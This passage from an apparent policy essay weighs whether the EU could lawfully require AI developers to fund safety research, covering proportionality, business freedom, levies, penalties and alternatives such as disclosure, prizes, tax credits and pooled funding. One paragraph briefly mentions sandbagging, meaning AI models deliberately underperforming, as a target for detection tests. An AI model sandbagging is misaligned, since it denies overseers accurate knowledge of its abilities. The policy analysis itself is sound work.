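All twelve groups argue that the duty is disproportionate, according to Bellona's *Article 23 on Trial* (2026). The environmental organisation supports the duty and has submitted arguments to the court, as has the group where Ardiff and Sundvor work. An AI mandate would have to pass the same three-part test of proportionality:

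- **Is the measure suitable?** The EU would need reason to believe that more spending produces useful safety research. The uncertainty Gan describes makes this harder to prove, although the legislature does not need certainty.
- **Is it necessary?** Companies would argue that disclosure or public grants could achieve the same aim with less interference. The EU could answer with evidence that it had tried these and that research remained inadequate.
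- **Is the burden excessive?** A 10% share would be easier to defend than one third, particularly if it exempted small companies and ended after a fixed period.

The Court usually gives EU institutions wide discretion on complex policy and intervenes only if a measure is "manifestly inappropriate". A mandate to invest in safety research is therefore defensible, but the institutions would still need to justify the amount they require. An estimate of the cost of developing the missing evaluation methods would be a much better justification than a comparison with nuclear plants.

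Companies would also invoke the freedom to conduct a business in Article 16 of the Charter. The EU can limit this freedom by law if the limit is proportionate and respects the essence of the right. An in-house target would interfere with how a company uses its researchers and computers, and a duty to publish would affect its trade secrets. A levy would leave those decisions to the company, so it may be easier to defend under the Charter even though it is harder to adopt under Article 114.

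Most leading developers do their research outside the EU, so a levy on their worldwide research budgets may also be disproportionate. The hypothetical company would pay $350 million even if only 20% of its revenue came from the EU. Scaling the levy to that share would reduce it to $70 million. The streaming rules, which use revenue in the country concerned, are a good model for this.

The penalties would need to match the cost of complying. If the company had worldwide turnover of $8 billion, the Act's maximum fine of 3% would be $240 million, less than the $350 million it could save each year by ignoring the mandate. The law would have to let the Commission recover the unpaid amount as well as impose a fine.

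### Alternatives to a mandate

Disclosure would interfere least with companies' research. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their computing power and that outside auditors verify the reports. He sees this as a first step towards slowing development, but the reports would also show whether companies' safety research was growing or shrinking. The EU could extend the reports to spending on salaries and grants, to cover work that needs little computing power.

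A revised Code could include such reports for companies that sign. The Commission might also try to add them to the technical documentation that the Act already requires, which includes the computing power used to train a model. But a company's wider research budget isn't clearly part of the documentation of one model, so amending the Act would be safer. Disclosure alone would not fund any research, and some companies might reduce their share if they saw that their rivals spent only 2%.

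Public funding deals with free-riding more directly, because governments can pay for work that benefits everyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists recent funding for resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI. The UK AI Security Institute awarded up to £4 million in seed grants, and the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to several causes that include technical work on resilience. But the report describes known resilience funding as small compared with investment in AI, such as the $500 billion that companies pledged over four years for OpenAI's Stargate data centres.

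Bengio and colleagues suggest that governments also use prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product that does not yet exist. The EU could promise €50 million for a test that detects sandbagging with a specified accuracy on models the test's developers have never seen. It would pay only if the test worked. This approach suits problems with a clear measure of success, but not open-ended research into why models behave as they do. It also makes taxpayers pay for work that the companies creating the risk could fund.

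Tax credits would let companies choose their own projects, but would bring back the problem of relabelling. They would also subsidise existing work. With a 25% credit, the hypothetical company would receive $47.5 million for the $190 million of safety research it already does. Ordinary credits are worth little to loss-making companies, and Epoch AI found that expenses were two to three times revenue at the three developers it examined. A refundable credit would help such companies but cost the public more. Member states control most business taxes, so the EU could not easily introduce one credit for all providers.

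Companies could instead pool their research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that mandatory insurance might lead them to do this. If AI companies had to insure themselves through a mutual insurer they owned together, the insurer could fund research that reduced claims for all of them. No company could benefit without contributing. But the insurer would have little reason to fund speculative work on kinds of AI that its members did not yet sell.

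The EU could also organise a pool without insurance. If ten providers needed a better test for hidden hacking ability and it cost $100 million to develop, each could pay $10 million, or larger companies could pay more. All of them, and the AI Office, could then use the test. This would be a much smaller intervention than a 10% mandate, and its connection to Article 55 would make it easier to justify legally. It would also let the EU find out, on a limited scale, whether compulsory funding produces methods that companies would not have developed on their own.
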